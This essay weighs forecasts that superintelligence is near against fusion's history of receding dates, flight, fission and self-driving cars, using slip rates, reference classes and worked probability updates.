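AI has less theory to guide it than fusion does. According to the post, it has no equivalent of the laws that govern fusion. One commenter adds that physicists can use those laws to rule out many approaches without building them. Physicists can also use them to work out how far they have to go. In 1978, researchers could calculate that their best laser result was more than 100,000 times too small for breakeven. Nobody can make a calculation like that for superintelligence, so a forecaster can't tell whether today's systems are most of the way there or only a small part of the way.

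But physicists who understood the forces on each particle still didn't foresee how a hot plasma would escape from its magnetic field. A commenter also denied that there is a consensus that tokamaks will supply practically useful energy. The author answered that something like 99% of people who have studied the subject think a tokamak could produce more energy than it takes in. That may be true, but producing net energy is a much easier goal than building a power station.

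World of Weird Things makes a related argument, that stars show fusion is possible, whereas nobody can say what AGI is. The human brain answers the first half of this fairly well, because it shows that matter can support general intelligence, though it doesn't show that anything can be far better than people at nearly everything. Neither stars nor brains show engineers how to build a working version. A star holds its plasma together with enormous gravity, which no reactor can copy, and neuroscientists don't know how the brain learns.

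Another reply to the post compares AGI to a bomb rather than a reactor. Uncontrolled fusion has worked since the first hydrogen bombs of the 1950s, and only controlled fusion is hard. The commenter argues that if AGI keeps itself going once it is built, its builders don't face that difficulty. An uncontrolled superintelligence would still fulfil the forecast, so developers might reach the milestone before they learn how to control what they have built.

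A fusion plant must also hold its plasma, make its own tritium and withstand the neutrons it produces, all at the same time and for months on end. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six comparable problems for AI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Its author thinks AGI will take as long as solving all six, and that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. The second claim is hard to defend after 2026, when models learned the rules of unfamiliar games from a few attempts.

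Software parts are easier to combine than reactor parts. Engineers can add a memory system to a model and test the combination the same day, while a fusion engineer may wait a decade to find out whether a wall material survives in a working plant. But the specification for superintelligence is much broader than that for a power station, which has one product. A persistent weakness in any one subject could delay superintelligence for years.

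### An agreed test of success

Fusion researchers can measure energy in and energy out, and customers can meter the electricity they receive, but superintelligence has no agreed measure. Donovan considers this the maddening difference between the two fields, since "we really don't know where we're aiming." *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* notes that a calculator would count as superintelligent on the wrong benchmark.

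This is a serious point against the forecasters. They can claim success early, as some did for AGI when GPT-6 Astra came out, or say that the real thing is still two years away. Engineers also find it harder to work towards a goal they can't measure.

The lack of a test is a weaker reason to expect a long wait, because it doesn't slow down AI itself. Developers have made plenty of progress using partial tests, such as whether a program runs or a proof is correct. Superintelligence should also be easier to recognise than AGI because the standard is so much higher. People may argue for years about whether a system matches an educated adult, but they would have less to argue about if it ran companies, designed drugs and won lawsuits far better than anyone alive.

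### Does the date recede?

The joke about fusion makes a claim that one can measure. Take two forecasts of the same event, made some years apart, and calculate

slip rate = (change in the forecast date) / (years between the forecasts)

A rate of 0 means the forecast date has not changed. At a rate of 1, the event always stays the same number of years away, as in the joke. A negative rate means the forecast date is getting earlier. If the rate stays at *s*, an event that forecasters put *W* years away will take *W*/(1 − *s*) years to arrive. At a rate of 0.5, a forecast of ten years becomes a wait of 20, and at 0.9 it becomes a wait of 100.

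The table applies this to the trend in published dates for a fusion demonstration plant, and to median dates from surveys of AI researchers.

| Forecasts compared | Change in date | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, 1993 and 2013 | 2012 to 2041 | 1.4 |
| Fusion, 2013 and 2023 | 2041, unchanged | 0 |
| AI, 1972 and 2016 | 2022 to 2061 | 0.9 |
| AI, 2016 and 2023 | 2061 to 2047 | −2 |

AI did behave like fusion for more than four decades, though the figure of 0.9 probably overstates the slip, because the 2016 survey set a higher bar than the 1972 one. Since 2016 the forecast dates have moved earlier, so Chambers's "perpetually" fairly describes AI before 2016 but not the last ten years.

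Individual forecasts follow much the same pattern. Legg's date for minimal AGI has not moved, so its slip rate is 0, and Hassabis's date for AGI has moved earlier. Other forecasts are too vague to test this way. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, quotes Altman as expecting superintelligence within "thousands of days", which might mean six years or sixteen.

Forecasters could all be predicting earlier dates because they are influenced by one another's enthusiasm, so the timing of intermediate milestones is better evidence. Lasers reached breakeven, fusion's most important milestone, more than forty years late, and tokamaks still haven't reached it. AI's early milestones were late too, but its recent ones in mathematics and programming came years ahead of most forecasts. Computers can check the answers in those subjects, though, and AI milestones that depend on the physical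 world have a worse record.

### Flight and fission

People who expect superintelligence soon point to other technologies. In the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists working on them. His examples are Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later, and Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction wouldn't work and produced one three years later.

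The Wright story comes from Wilbur himself. *Great Aviation Quotes* quotes his speech in Paris on 5 November 1908: "I said to my brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years." In another account by Wilbur, in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he predicted that people would fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". The two are compatible, since Wilbur was 34 in 1901. Orville later remembered the remark as "Not within a thousand years", which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission also records.

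All three versions date from after the event, and the original was a discouraged remark at the end of a bad season, not a considered forecast. The brothers' 1901 glider had much less lift than the published formula predicted. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes and found serious errors in the published figures. Within months they had good evidence that Wilbur was wrong. Outsiders did not have this evidence. In October 1903, 69 days before the brothers flew, a New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

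The account of Fermi's doubts needs more correction. It comes from his colleague Leo Szilard, who recorded it long afterwards in *America 1938 through November 1940*. Early in 1939 Szilard heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, and saw that a chain reaction might be possible if each split released more neutrons. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he called it a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked how remote, he answered "ten per cent". Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means we may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells the exchange in today's debate about AI.

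Fermi gave a probability rather than a date. He doubted that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, but by 24 February a news release quoted him as saying that one was certainly possible (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*). On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn observed the neutrons, and Fermi's own experiment soon confirmed them. The Columbia physicists estimated that each split released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi's group achieved one on 2 December 1942 (Byers 2002, *Fermi and Szilard*), nearly four years after his few weeks of scepticism.

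The atomic bomb is a better example of a breakthrough that nobody could describe. In the spring of 1939, Fermi, Niels Bohr and the leading French group all thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart says the French were entirely right about the bombs people then had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. About a year later, physicists in Britain realised that they could separate enough of a rare form of uranium for a bomb, and Louis Turner at Princeton suggested that a reactor could make a new element, plutonium, that might also work. Each idea led to a bomb by 1945.

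Even Szilard, who had been looking for a chain reaction since 1933, gave up a few weeks before he heard about fission. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea because he couldn't make it work.

Fission also had trouble getting money at first. Szilard recalled that from June 1939 to April 1940 nobody in the United States was running experiments on whether a chain reaction was possible, while his group waited for $6,000 from the government. Then the war made the bomb urgent, and money stopped being the obstacle. This supports the view that fusion has taken so long in large part because people were willing to spend so little on it.

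These stories show that experts can be wrong about things that are nearly within reach, but not how often, because people retell them only when the technology arrived and forget the pessimists who were right. British physicists, for example, were right to dismiss Szilard's proposals in the mid-1930s, because the mechanisms he had in mind couldn't have worked.

So expert doubt is still evidence, though perhaps not very strong. Suppose experts call a technology distant 90% of the time when it really is distant, and 60% of the time when it will arrive within five years. Someone who gave it a 20% chance of arriving within five years should lower that to about 14% after hearing experts call it distant. In any case, the leaders of today's AI companies are saying the opposite of what Wilbur Wright said. Their optimism needs checking against cases in which insiders were too hopeful.

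### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars, which unlike fusion are a kind of AI, also took longer than predicted. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could use them. Google's project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after his forecast. Other companies missed their dates by more, and some gave up.

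Driverless taxis had partly arrived by the autumn of 2026, when Waymo served 15 American cities, according to 商傳媒. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that in September the company was still letting in people who had signed up in San Diego and Tampa. By 14 October anyone in either city could use the app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

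*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. It reported six collisions per million miles in the third quarter, counting even minor contact, the lowest rate in seven quarters. But the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, and Waymo kept them off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Remote staff had to help a stopped car about four times per 100 rides.

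The business isn't profitable yet either. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

Brin's forecast was off by three years or has yet to come true, depending on what counts as the arrival of self-driving cars. Judging forecasts of superintelligence will probably also depend on the definition if AI masters some subjects years before the rest, just as Waymo's cars drive well in 15 cities but don't operate in most others.

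Self-driving cars were slow to arrive because a company can't remove the driver until the car deals safely with rare events, and a mistake can kill someone. A language model that makes mistakes can still be useful if a person or a computer checks its work, which is why AI spread so quickly among programmers. AI research mostly tolerates mistakes too, since a failed experiment only wastes time and money. Medicine, law and running a company are more like driving. The comparison with driving therefore weakens forecasts of SAR less than forecasts that AI will soon be better at everything.

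### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. But AI resembles many things, and each class leads to a different answer. Suppose that today's ten-year forecasts of superintelligence are wrong by the same factor as some earlier forecast was.

| Earlier forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ten years would become |
|---|---|---|---|
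| Powered flight (Wright, 1901) | 50 years | 2 years | 5 months |
| AI solves a problem like Navier–Stokes (researchers, 2024) | 30 years | Under 2 years | 7 months |
| Self-driving cars in one city (Brin, 2012) | 5 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 40 years |
| Breakeven in laser fusion (US officials, 1975) | 3 years | 47 years | 160 years |

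Someone who already has an opinion can find an analogy to match it. *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, compares today's AI to aircraft and human-level AI to the Moon. Aircraft changed the world, but no improvement in them would have taken anyone to the Moon, because that required rockets. Brooks is unusually honest about how he chose this analogy, saying he started with his beliefs and then found one that fitted them.

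His analogy clearly expresses the view that AI needs a breakthrough, but we can't use it to predict a date. In his version, deep learning around 2010 is the equivalent of the Wrights' first powered flight. People reached the Moon 66 years after that flight, which would put human-level AI in 2076. But the first liquid-fuelled rocket flew in 1926, only 23 years after the Wrights' flight, so the AI equivalent of the rocket might be due in 2033.

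A reader of his essay objects to the Moon comparison because there are many useful systems between today's AI and human-level AI, but nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon. The reader prefers a comparison with chemistry. People once believed that only a vital force could produce the substances in living things, but chemists then made them one after another, and the reader expects AI researchers to build the parts of a mind gradually too. The reader concedes that useful partial systems might tempt people to persist with an approach that can't reach human-level AI, like building longer ladders to the Moon, but says these systems might also turn out to be parts of the rocket.

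There is no neutral way to pick the right reference class. A forecaster can at least use several, say why each fits, and choose them before seeing what probabilities they imply. The result is a starting probability, which the forecaster should then adjust using direct evidence about AI.

Suppose a forecaster decides that one in ten comparable promises comes true within ten years, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that AI's recent progress is four times as likely if superintelligence is less than ten years away as if it isn't. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. With the same evidence, a forecaster who started at 2% would reach about 8%, and one who started at 30% would reach 63%. The choice of reference class still matters after accounting for the evidence, but proportionally less than before.

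Fusion may be most useful for choosing the "four times" in this calculation. The tokamak trend shows that progress on an intermediate measure can be fast while the goal is still far off. A forecaster who had never heard of fusion might have taken AI's progress to be ten times as likely if superintelligence is near, and gone from 10% to 53%. Learning about tokamaks is a good reason to lower that to about 31%. The differences between the two fields, such as AI's cheap experiments and products that sell, are a reason to raise the estimate part of the way back. But a forecaster who has already lowered the starting probability because of fusion could count the same failure twice by also using it to discount the evidence.
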